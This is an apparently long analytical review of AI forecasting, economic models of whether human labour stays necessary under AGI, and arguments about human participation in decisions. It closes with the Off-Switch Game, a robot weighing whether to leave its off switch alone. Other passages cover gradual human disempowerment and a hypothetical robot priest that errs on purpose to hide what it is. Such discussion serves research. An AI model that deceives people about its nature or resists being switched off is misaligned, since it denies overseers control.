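In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who is more bullish than most, had predicted a top score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

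Specialists made the same mistake about AI research. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) based its forecast on the length of task that models can complete, which was doubling about every 170 days. At that pace, models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years, and automation might start to speed up AI research substantially around then. METR measured a speed-up after little more than one year.

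But the most bullish forecasters erred in the other direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their own scenario predicted. By July they had raised that figure to about 75%. By their latest estimate, AI-driven acceleration is now five months ahead of the scenario. Their forecast dates have also moved. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought Kokotajlo's date for fully automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecasts in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and the large revision came three months later. Because one company's data can shift these forecasts by more than a year, the next set of data could shift them back.

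Todd's scoring is a good reason to distrust confident claims that vastly superhuman AI is decades away, but it is weaker support for any particular date. The misses described here also concern test scores and revenue, which are easy to count. Forecasts may instead have overestimated AI's effects on society, if Ball is right that people in the industry would have expected today's models to eliminate far more jobs than they have.

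### Far ahead in some fields, behind in others

Tests of research judgment show how uneven the progress is. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment so that programming skill would not affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. They measured judgment by how much computing power a researcher needed to match the expert's score, so needing half as much counted as twice the judgment. On this measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 times the expert standard, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

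The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead over the experts could be slight or very large. The trend depends even more on the measure. The best models' economy has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn found no change of pace in final scores, with a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout. A forecast based on the first measure puts superhuman research years earlier than one based on the second.

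Models do worse when they have to choose the problem themselves than when it is given to them, as it is in TasteVal. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Models also struggle to choose the next step in a biology laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records, gave AI agents everything the scientists had known at the time, and compared the agents' choices with what the lab did. The best two agents, one of them Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well, and a human contribution as small as a one-sentence hint greatly improved their results, so they seem to have had the knowledge but missed which parts of it mattered.

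Results are similar for judging other people's ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

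The last three of these tests use human choices as the answer key, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. These tests can show that models don't yet choose as experts do, but not that a model has overtaken the experts, and this will become a serious weakness as models improve.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe the wider pattern as a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof or run a program, which gives developers an easily obtained signal to train on. There is no comparable check for whether a model chose a dull question. Thinking Machines makes a similar distinction between chess and mathematics and other domains, and this year's AI proofs of famous conjectures fit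 the pattern. The tests above are better evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing, since most measure performance at only one point in time, and in TasteVal a model overtook the experts at a fairly open-ended task.

So the objection may hold in some fields well before others, even within a single project. Suppose a hospital commissions a new booking system. An AI might write the software far better than any programmer, but be worse than an experienced consultant at noticing that the nurses' complaints about the old system are really about a shortage of beds. Having a programmer approve each line would then only slow the project down, while having someone talk to the nurses would improve the result.

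Uneven progress is less comforting if AI research is one of the areas where AI improves quickly. A company with an AI that is superhuman at AI research could set it to work on whatever its models do badly, including working out what nurses mean. This is why the AI Futures Project puts so much weight on AI research. But such an AI can only train away a weakness that it can measure, and nobody has a good measure of open-ended judgment.

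### How fast it would spread into work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they disagree with Jurkovic about the consequences. They think the timing of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how capable the models are. A hospital, for example, has to rewrite its procedures, retrain staff, settle who is liable and persuade patients, and a more capable model would speed up little of this work.

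Kapoor (2025) and the AI 2027 forecasters agreed in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* that models would probably max out existing benchmarks by 2028, but that high scores are not the same as doing a job. Unless a much stronger form of AI arrived, they expected systems to keep failing at routine real-world tasks because of rare errors, and to stay unsuitable for high-assurance settings through at least 2029. A year later the forecasters put at least a one-in-three chance on AI being able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their forecast is about ability, so an accountant could believe it and still reasonably expect to have clients in 2029.

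Some evidence suggests that organisations hold AI back. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports on a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because the time people needed to review the code cancelled out the gains. On Kapoor and colleagues' view, this is slow adoption within a company. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize would see it as another example of their vacuum cleaner argument, because the reviewer is the bottleneck and the company has every reason to remove her once the code is reliable enough.

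Slow institutional change also protects human participation mainly within existing organisations. An old insurer may take 15 years to reorganise its claims department, but a new one that starts with AI has no claims department to reorganise. The new insurer would still need years to obtain a licence, raise capital and earn customers' trust, but that delay does not depend on how quickly the old insurer can change its habits. Competition may therefore force the old insurer to reorganise faster than it would choose to.

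## Economic theory of whether people stay necessary

Being worse than AI at every task would not in itself put people out of work. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from operating. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, people gain by specialising in whatever they are least bad at and trading for the rest. The English economist David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently. The principle suggests that people would have a place in the economy however far AI surpassed them, but it does not determine what they would earn.

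### Comparative advantage and its limit

Suppose a person can produce 1 unit of research or 2 units of care in an hour, and an AI can produce 100 units of research or 20 of care. The AI is 100 times as productive in research but only 10 times as productive in care. To provide one unit of care, the AI gives up 5 units of research and the person gives up half a unit, so the person should specialise in care. An hour of her care saves the AI six minutes, in which it can produce 10 units of research, while she could have produced only 1 in the whole hour.

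Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a popular version of this argument that likens people beside AI to ants beside people. Even a far superior AI might find it worth trading with people, because its time is limited and doing one task means leaving another undone.

The same numbers limit her pay. If an hour of AI costs $100, the AI provides care at $5 a unit, so nobody has a reason to pay her more than $10 an hour. If the AI's price falls to $1 an hour, that limit falls to 10 cents. She has the same work in both cases, but at today's prices she could not live on 10 cents an hour.

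But her costs would fall as fast as her pay if AI made everything she needed, because her hour always exchanges for up to six minutes of the AI's time. Ten cents would then buy what $10 bought before. However, AI cannot make everything plentiful. Bread needs land, and if the owners of data centres and solar farms outbid farmers for it, bread could become more expensive while her pay fell. So comparative advantage gives people work as long as AI time is scarce, but whether they can live on the pay depends on the price of land, energy and anything else that both people and machines need.

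### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models a whole economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do. Restrepo assumes that every kind of work, including physical and social work, can be done with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. AGI makes it possible to automate everything, but some automation may still cost more than it is worth.

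Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work grows without limit or its value becomes infinite. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. His possible examples of bottlenecks include producing food and energy, science, logistics, national security and decision making. He suggests that crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and academic economics may be supplementary.

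Restrepo's main result is that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work. He explains why this doesn't contradict Ricardo, though it seems to. Suppose that research and care are both bottlenecks, and that AI does only research while people do only care. As compute grows, research keeps doubling, but care hardly grows because the number of people hardly changes. Soon more research adds almost nothing to the economy because there is too little care to go with it. The economy can keep growing only if AI provides care as well. People may still provide care alongside AI, but an hour of their care is then worth only as much as the compute AI would need to replace it.

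In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, long-run output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the total supply of compute, H is all human work measured by the compute needed to replicate it, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, extra compute makes workers more valuable because the economy needs both. Afterwards the two simply add up. Each person earns A times the compute it would take to replace her. Anyone doing supplementary work that AI has not taken over earns less than that, since otherwise it would pay to automate the job.

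In this case, workers' share of all income is H / (Q + H), which shrinks towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that civilisation's computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. On the higher estimate, eight billion brains amount to about 10²⁸. Workers would therefore receive about 1% of all income once total compute reached 10³⁰, and compute could still grow by a factor of 10²⁴ after that.

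Fortune (2026) reported the paper as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo is more cautious and calls this an "intriguing possibility". It would also provide weak job security. A potter could keep her workshop in this economy because nobody needs to use compute to make pots, but growth would continue if she closed it. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." He also counts decision making among the bottlenecks, so his model gives no economic protection to the role that Thinking Machines most wants people to keep.

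Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He imagines a representative group of workers moving to a zone without AI and producing what they produced before. If they produced more there than outside, the economy outside would have been wasting their labour, and he assumes that markets prevent such waste. The argument depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that real workers in such a zone would have to bid against the AI economy for land and materials, but he expects AI to expand the supply of these too. His economy before AGI also runs on human work alone, so the result shows only that wages would at least match what people could earn without any machines.

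### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches a gloomier conclusion about wages with a similar model. It divides all jobs into small, unchanging tasks and ranks them by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do the tasks below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Because the tasks complement each other, workers benefit when investors build more machines for the automated tasks. But each newly automated task also pushes workers into the ones that remain. If automation outpaces investment by enough, so many people move into the remaining tasks that human labour stops being scarce. A unit of labour then earns no more than a unit of capital, even though some tasks still require people.

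The authors simulated four futures.

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Complexity has no upper limit, and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Complexity has an upper limit, which machines reach in 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete, while growth eventually settles at 18% a year |
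| Aggressive AGI | Machines reach the limit in five years | Wages collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Wages collapse, then recover from about year nine as investment catches up |

The outcome depends crucially on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh think they do because the brain has finite computing power. If so, AI can eventually do every task, and the wage collapses however much people save or invest. In their model, as in Restrepo's, the wage never falls below what a worker could produce without machines, so the two papers differ less than they seem to. But workers start well above that floor because machines already do about 61% of the tasks. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, falling to the floor costs workers nearly two-thirds of their starting wage.

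Two extensions have opposite effects on wages. If a fixed resource such as minerals accounts for a tenth of output, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. If AI also automates research, technology improves so fast that wages can rise, although workers' share of income keeps falling. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely but did not build a model that combines them, so they cannot say which would be larger.

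### When scarce human tasks hold back growth

Other economists expect people to remain necessary for decades. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat every task as a possible weak link. Their central assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (how easily more of one task can make up for less of another) is below one, so no amount of one task fully replaces another. A restaurant with unlimited ingredients and tables but only one waiter can serve only as many meals as he can carry. If AI supplied infinite amounts of every task but one, the last task would still limit total output, and anyone who could do it would be valuable.

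Jones and Tonetti support this picture with economic history. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines help little if they only improve tasks that are already automated. They estimated which tasks businesses automated each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call this measurement heroic.

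If AI continues the historical pattern, their model projects annual growth of only 2.5% by 2075. In a second version, where the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes explode, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links are gone. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits but speed up the risks, because damage to one link can disable the whole chain.

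Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the difference between economists' modest forecasts and the industry's dramatic ones to this view of bottlenecks. The dates in Jones and Tonetti's simulations also depend on the assumption that past automation, in the whole economy or in one fast-moving industry, is a good guide to the speed of future automation. The forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 predict a break with both records. If they are right, the dates could be badly wrong even if the theory of weak links is sound.

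Weak links also protect people only while some necessary task remains that AI cannot do. Korinek and Suh also assume that tasks are complements, yet in their model wages still collapse once AI can do every task. The economists therefore largely agree that tasks are complements, and their important disagreement is about whether AI will ever be able to do all of them.

Physical work is one item that might last on that list. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) observes that seeing, moving and handling objects often require far more computation than logic does. It finds that people could keep physical bottleneck work, and with it a share of a growing economy, for a long time. They would keep it forever only if some tasks required infinite compute or compute stopped growing, and either condition would contradict one of Restrepo's two premises. A large but finite compute requirement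 would only delay his result.

People might also stay necessary for checking AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the true limit on growth is the cost of human verification. Companies that run large numbers of AI agents without enough oversight would produce work that looks valuable but isn't, and the rest of the economy would bear the damage. This argument turns the safety reason for keeping people in the loop into an economic one, and a world with vastly more AI output could need more human checking than today's. But the result depends on AI being unable to take over the checking. On Restrepo's first premise it could, since checking is also work that can be done with a finite amount of compute.

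### Being needed and being wanted

Suppose AI can do every task as well as a person for some affordable amount of compute. People could still receive money in three ways, none of which depends on their work being necessary to the economy.

Customers might prefer a person for some services, but Restrepo doubts that this preference is as strong as people think. He imagines an AI therapist as skilled as the world's best practitioners and available at any hour, and asks whether patients would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best treatment because it lacked "the human touch". These examples are persuasive because patients want to get well, but the argument is weaker for a wedding speech by the bride's sister, whose value lies partly in who gives it. If a customer is paying for a person as such, no amount of compute can provide the same service,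 and Restrepo's ceiling on wages does not apply. Even so, the economy would not need these workers, and their jobs would depend on customers who want a person and have money to spend.

Even this demand could weaken. Korinek and Suh, drawing on earlier work by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, describe a robot priest with more emotional intelligence than a human one. The robot might perform slightly imperfectly so that nobody notices it is a robot. Anyone willing to pay extra for a human priest would then need a reliable way to tell them apart.

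The law might also reserve certain roles for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. If there were enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages would keep growing after full automation became possible. But a law that makes a human judge necessary for a valid verdict doesn't make one necessary for a fair verdict. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer, defendants would have good reason to demand them, and the law would be hard to defend on performance, so its supporters would have to appeal to self-government or safety instead. The law would also last only as long as people had enough political power to maintain it, so it cannot be the original source of that power.

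A person who owns a share in a data centre, by contrast, receives income whether or not anyone needs or wants her work. Since most income in Restrepo's model goes to the owners of compute, he suggests taxing it to fund a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and distributing the returns. Either could make people much richer than wages do now. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) see the central challenge as political if machines strip human expertise of its economic value. They see managing the transition between jobs as the main problem if new kinds of expertise emerge instead.

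### The intelligence curse

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that people who lose their economic value will probably lose their political influence too. They compare future AI economies with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten the position of those in charge by voting or revolting. A state that relies on taxing its citizens has an incentive to build schools and run fair courts because educated, secure citizens produce more, whereas a state that lives on oil needs only enough educated people to get the oil to port.

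AI could weaken these incentives further than oil does. An oil state still needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, but AI and robots could do those jobs too. Its rulers also have a reason to develop the rest of the economy because oil, unlike AI, eventually runs out. Drago and Laine warn that a state would be starting to resemble a rentier state if the share of its revenue from AI companies approached the share that Norway (roughly 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%) gets from oil. In the average rich country, all corporate taxes together made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022.

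Parents may want human teachers, but that alone won't preserve jobs such as teaching, because somebody has to pay for the schools. If the state no longer profits from educated workers and parents no longer earn wages, the demand for human teachers will exist without the money to pay them.

Drago and Laine recognise that resource-rich countries have a mixed record. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. But between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway did better still, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Research cited in the essays finds that countries with fairly strong democracies before they discovered oil avoided the usual political damage.

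Norway's example is encouraging because the leading American AI companies also operate in an established democracy. Pensioners are another encouraging case. They produce little for the market, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners have working children, and workers expect to grow old, so much of their support comes from people the economy still needs. Neither example shows how much power votes would have if nobody could strike and automated police made revolt impossible. Drago and Laine expect this in autocracies, where they think cheap autonomous drones and better surveillance would remove the threat that led Oman's rulers to share. They think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, but not sufficient.

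Redistribution is the obvious remedy, and Mechanize's founders rely on it. Drago and Laine reply that a country which taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind rivals that didn't. Their argument is stronger the more easily the companies could move. Norway taxes oil heavily and the oil can't be moved, but companies can build new data centres in another country. An agreement among the few states that host most of the compute would reduce the problem, if they could reach one.

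Some readers of *The Intelligence Curse* reject its premise. One commenter said he did not believe the standard account of the resource curse. Another argued that AI capable of automating the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to make job losses a secondary concern. The second objection is more serious because Drago and Laine's argument assumes that some people still control the AI. If nobody does, it matters little whether governments have an incentive to fund schools.

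### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over society in small steps, without any AI deliberately seizing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the mechanism in three areas. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, AI produces most of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an effective bureaucracy that citizens have few ways to influence. A change in one area can make the others worse, and the result is effectively irreversible.

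Tom Davidson replies to each part in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. On the economy, he accepts that wages would disappear but points out that people would still own the capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own income, governments could tax more than half of it. This is a strong reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would become poor, but it does little for the many people who own almost nothing, and Davidson himself expects wealth to become very concentrated. Living on capital also makes people more dependent on the state that enforces their property rights, because people with no saleable skills can't go back to work if they lose what they own.

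Davidson thinks Kulveit and colleagues make "a great point" about culture. Societies whose ideas left people unable to feed or defend themselves have tended to lose out, so culture has had to keep people productive. That constraint ends when machines do the producing. Davidson replies that people would still control demand for culture because they would have the money. Davidson also expects that people who chose harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, so others would copy those who were flourishing. But Davidson treats people's preferences as too independent of their culture. A teenager's idea of flourishing comes partly from what she watches, and if AI supplies nearly all of it, her idea of whom to copy may change.

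On politics, he asks how the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were aligned. They could ask a truthful adviser what was happening, and there would be few enough of them to coordinate. He therefore thinks extreme concentration of power among people is about ten times as likely as aligned AI leaving everyone powerless. But people can keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the name of the king, who has no say in how the government spends it. A president who approved every recommendation from her AI staff could end up similarly powerless, even if each recommendation was honest.

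For everyone else, Davidson suggests AI advocates that actively represent each person's political interests. These would help a lot if citizens' main problem were that they couldn't follow a 2,000-page budget, but less if it were a lack of bargaining power. A union with brilliant negotiators still needs members whose absence would hurt the employer. Citizens with advocates would still have to rely on their votes, their property and the law, which are the same protections that *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts will erode.

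Jedlička objects that this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh contain feedback that makes things worse but almost none that makes them better. In both, people slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible given the history of social conflict. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour can cause a run on a sound bank, and the expectation of mass unemployment could similarly produce strikes or new laws while companies still needed workers. This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth decline, but it doesn't establish who would win the conflict. People's chances would be better if they acted before their labour lost its value.

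### Whether one company can keep people needed

Thinking Machines cites *The Intelligence Curse* when it warns that "Power that needs nothing from people loses the incentive to care" about them. This suggests a more ambitious reading of the company's plan, in which cultivating people's knowledge at work would make AI more useful and also keep people economically necessary, preserving the bargaining power that self-government seems to require. Drago and Laine describe two ways out of the resource curse, one of which is an economy with human labour at its centre. On this reading, Thinking Machines would be trying to build the tools for such an economy, and the performance reason matters partly because it protects self-government.

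That would answer part of Jurkovic's objection, since the company would be trying to prevent a future in which people are unnecessary instead of overlooking it. But it might not succeed. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Suppose Thinking Machines sold the care worker a tool that doubled her output to 4 units an hour. While an hour of AI cost $100, the ceiling on her pay would double from $10 to $20. If the price of AI then fell to $1, the ceiling would fall to 20 cents. The tool would still be valuable to her, but doubling her output once cannot offset a hundredfold fall in the price of AI. To keep the ceiling from falling, the tool would have to keep raising her output as fast as AI got cheaper.

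Creating new kinds of work has the same limit. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argued that the market was automating too much, called this a market failure, and proposed redirecting AI towards new tasks for people. If they are right, a single company cannot be expected to correct the failure, because its competitors still profit from automation. Korinek and Suh doubt that new tasks would be safe from AI. They point out that writing prompts for a language model was a new job made up of old abilities, such as deciding what one wants, writing it down and judging the reply. An AI that had all those abilities could do the new job as soon as it appeared.

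Timing affects how much a company or a government can achieve. Korinek and Suh calculated the effects of a planner slowing automation just enough to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their 20-year scenario, the planner would not need to intervene until year 14. The economy would forgo little output at first, but eventually almost 100% of its potential. A government might impose that loss for a time, although it would face pressure from other countries. A company that tried would lose its customers much earlier, unless they valued human participation for its own sake. So Thinking Machines could probably keep people involved while the alternative was only slightly cheaper, and it might use that time to improve its tools or win support for binding rules.

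The company's promise that customers will own their models could also help by giving them income that doesn't depend on their labour. But in Restrepo's model most income goes to the owners of compute. An AI model is more like a recipe, which is worth little to its owner if others have one just as good or if the owner can't afford the compute to use it. A restaurant that owned a model trained on its chef's knowledge would therefore benefit only while that knowledge was hard to copy. The company's plan also requires the chef herself to remain hard to copy, because the ceiling on her wage would disappear only if she kept contributing something that no affordable amount of compute could replace.

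## Formal arguments about what human input adds

If compute can't replace everything the chef contributes, the exception is most likely her knowledge. An AI that cooks and plans better than she does may lack information she has, such as that her fish supplier is unreliable on Mondays, or that she would rather close for the night than serve frozen cod. Anyone who watched the deliveries could learn about the supplier, but the choice about the cod depends on her preferences, so that information has to come from her in some way. Arguments for human participation often conflate these two kinds of knowledge, although improvements in AI affect the need for human input very differently in each case.

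### Knowledge on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that much of an economy depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. He was answering economists who thought a well-informed planning board could run an economy, and he conceded that a group of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But a board that works from statistics cannot use these local facts, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

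The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell, which adds another obstacle. A woman can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how, so she could not send the explanation to a planning board even if she had time.

1. Good decisions in most work depend on facts about particular circumstances.
2. These facts are scattered among many people, soon go out of date, and are partly tacit.
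3. So no central authority can collect them in time and in a usable form.
4. So whoever is on the spot should make the decisions or at least take part in them.
5. Whoever is on the spot is a person.
6. So people should take part in the decisions.

In 1945 nobody needed to defend step 5, because only a person could run a kitchen. Thinking Machines plausibly argues that AI "must itself be distributed" to benefit from distributed knowledge. But its further claim, that AI must work with people and "not in their stead", depends on step 5, and the essay gives no argument for that step. A restaurant could have its own AI, with cameras over the stoves and access to the till, that learned all day from that one kitchen. This system would be on the spot in every sense that matters to steps 1 to 4, so the need for distributed AI doesn't establish a need for people to work alongside it.

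Tacit knowledge is a weaker obstacle than it looks. Polanyi's point that people know more than they can tell explains why engineers could not write down rules for recognising a face, but software has learned to do it from examples. An AI could also learn by watching a chef who cannot describe her technique. Know-how does keep changing as customers react, but whoever does the work gets the feedback, so an AI that set prices would see the resulting sales.

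### When knowledge can travel

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, dispute the argument earlier, at step 3. They model a firm with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. Since no contract can cover every contingency, each party's effort depends partly on how well it would do if the relationship ended. A manager who owns her ovens has more reason to study the neighbourhood's tastes, because she could profit from what she learns without the chain. If her knowledge can't be transferred, the business does best when she owns the ovens. If AI can record and transfer it, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the ovens, and the gains from coordinating the cafés may outweigh her loss of motivation.

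Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. Suppose there are N similar cafés and headquarters can keep track of K of them. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated return that she could get on her own. Central ownership is then better whenever

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Take 100 cafés and α = 0.2. If headquarters can follow only ten of them, coordination has to multiply returns about twelvefold before this condition holds. If AI lets it follow all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough. (Central ownership can also be better when the condition fails.)

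The process began long before today's AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters told each shop when to mix dough, call in more staff and hand out free samples, and the managers' job was to carry out the plan. This is a fairly easy case because cookies are a standard product, but a shop manager in 1975 might well have described her feel for the afternoon rush as something no head office could know.

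Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also move knowledge from headquarters to local businesses. Much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local work follows a manual. AI could give an independent restaurant owner the demand forecasts that only a chain can afford now. This is a good objection to the prediction that AI will centralise business, provided that AI spreads widely and stays under human control, as Goldfarb assumes. It helps Thinking Machines less, because it concerns which business has the AI, and the independent owner might contribute nothing except ownership.

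Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect that even an economy run entirely by AI would leave some decisions to local systems, because signals take time to travel. A rover on Mars, for example, has to act on its own, so decisions can be highly decentralised without any people on site.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say people have an advantage for now in rare cases with little data, such as unusual medical scans, and in skills that depend on touch or on reading a face, though they expect these advantages to shrink. In their model, a manager who expects headquarters to copy her know-how has less reason to develop any. Owning an AI model herself could restore some of that motivation, which suggests a use for Thinking Machines' products in the meantime.

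Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues more broadly that AI systems cut off from people become both dangerous and less useful because they lose feedback, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. He cites Japan's Kaizen system, in which factory workers improved their own step of production once they received well-chosen information about the other steps. But he adds that nobody can teach every line worker everything about making a car, so managers have to bet on what matters most. An AI at each station would not have that limitation, so while the example is good evidence for the value of local feedback, it is weaker evidence that a person has to supply it.

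### Knowing what people want

Better sensors don't address all of Hayek's argument. He also described the economic problem as using resources well "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". A camera can show how the chef makes her sauce, but not how much she minds serving frozen cod. If a model of her wishes differs from what she says after careful thought, the natural response is to correct the model.

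This changes who needs to take part. A shopkeeper knows what her customers like, but an AI could learn that from the customers. Only she can supply what she wants from her shop, such as whether she would give up some profit to close on Sundays. The argument from preferences therefore supports a role for owners, customers and patients, but hardly any for a claims handler at an insurance company, whose own wishes have little bearing on how the company should settle a claim.

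People also aren't always the best predictors of their own preferences. Many buy gym memberships that they hardly use, and a forecast based on their bank records might have been more accurate than their own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that machines may always struggle to learn human preferences perfectly, especially unusual ones. That is probably true, but a system doesn't need perfect predictions to outperform people who are often wrong about themselves. If someone has a settled taste, such as a liking for peppermint ice cream, asking them about it could eventually tell the system nothing new.

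Other preferences may not exist until someone has chosen. A couple naming their daughter may have no favourite until they have said a dozen names aloud and argued about them. An AI could try to predict their choice, but that depends on what they come across while deciding, and they might have been happy with any of several names. If the AI picks one of these, or picks which names to show them, it helps bring about the outcome it predicted. A more intelligent AI would have the same problem, because there was no single answer to find before the couple chose.

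*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a forum essay, argues that people cannot become unnecessary for working out what they would decide, because a process that ignored how they would decide would not be following their decisions. It holds that a superintelligence that foresees a person's decision does not take it away from her, any more than the laws of physics do. Since such a system could steer her toward almost any decision, the essay proposes considering the many ways her life might go without that interference, and treating what she would decide in those lives as legitimately hers.

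That is true, but it is minimal participation, because the AI could consult an accurate model of the couple and never speak to them. A commenter on the essay worries that people who defer to AI will also fail to develop the skills they need to make decisions. For some choices, a prediction cannot replace the choice. An accurate forecast that a woman would accept a marriage proposal does not make her engaged. Her answer matters because it is hers, so the case for asking her rests on self-government rather than on the information she provides.

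### The off-switch game

Even a person who knows what she wants can make mistakes when she intervenes, so a capable system needs some rule for when to let her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case in which a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot aims only to benefit the human, but it is uncertain what would benefit her.

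If the human never makes mistakes, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, because she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. Waiting is strictly better as long as the robot assigns some probability to both possibilities, even if it is nearly certain that the action is good. The robot therefore has an incentive to leave its off switch alone, although nobody programmed it to obey.

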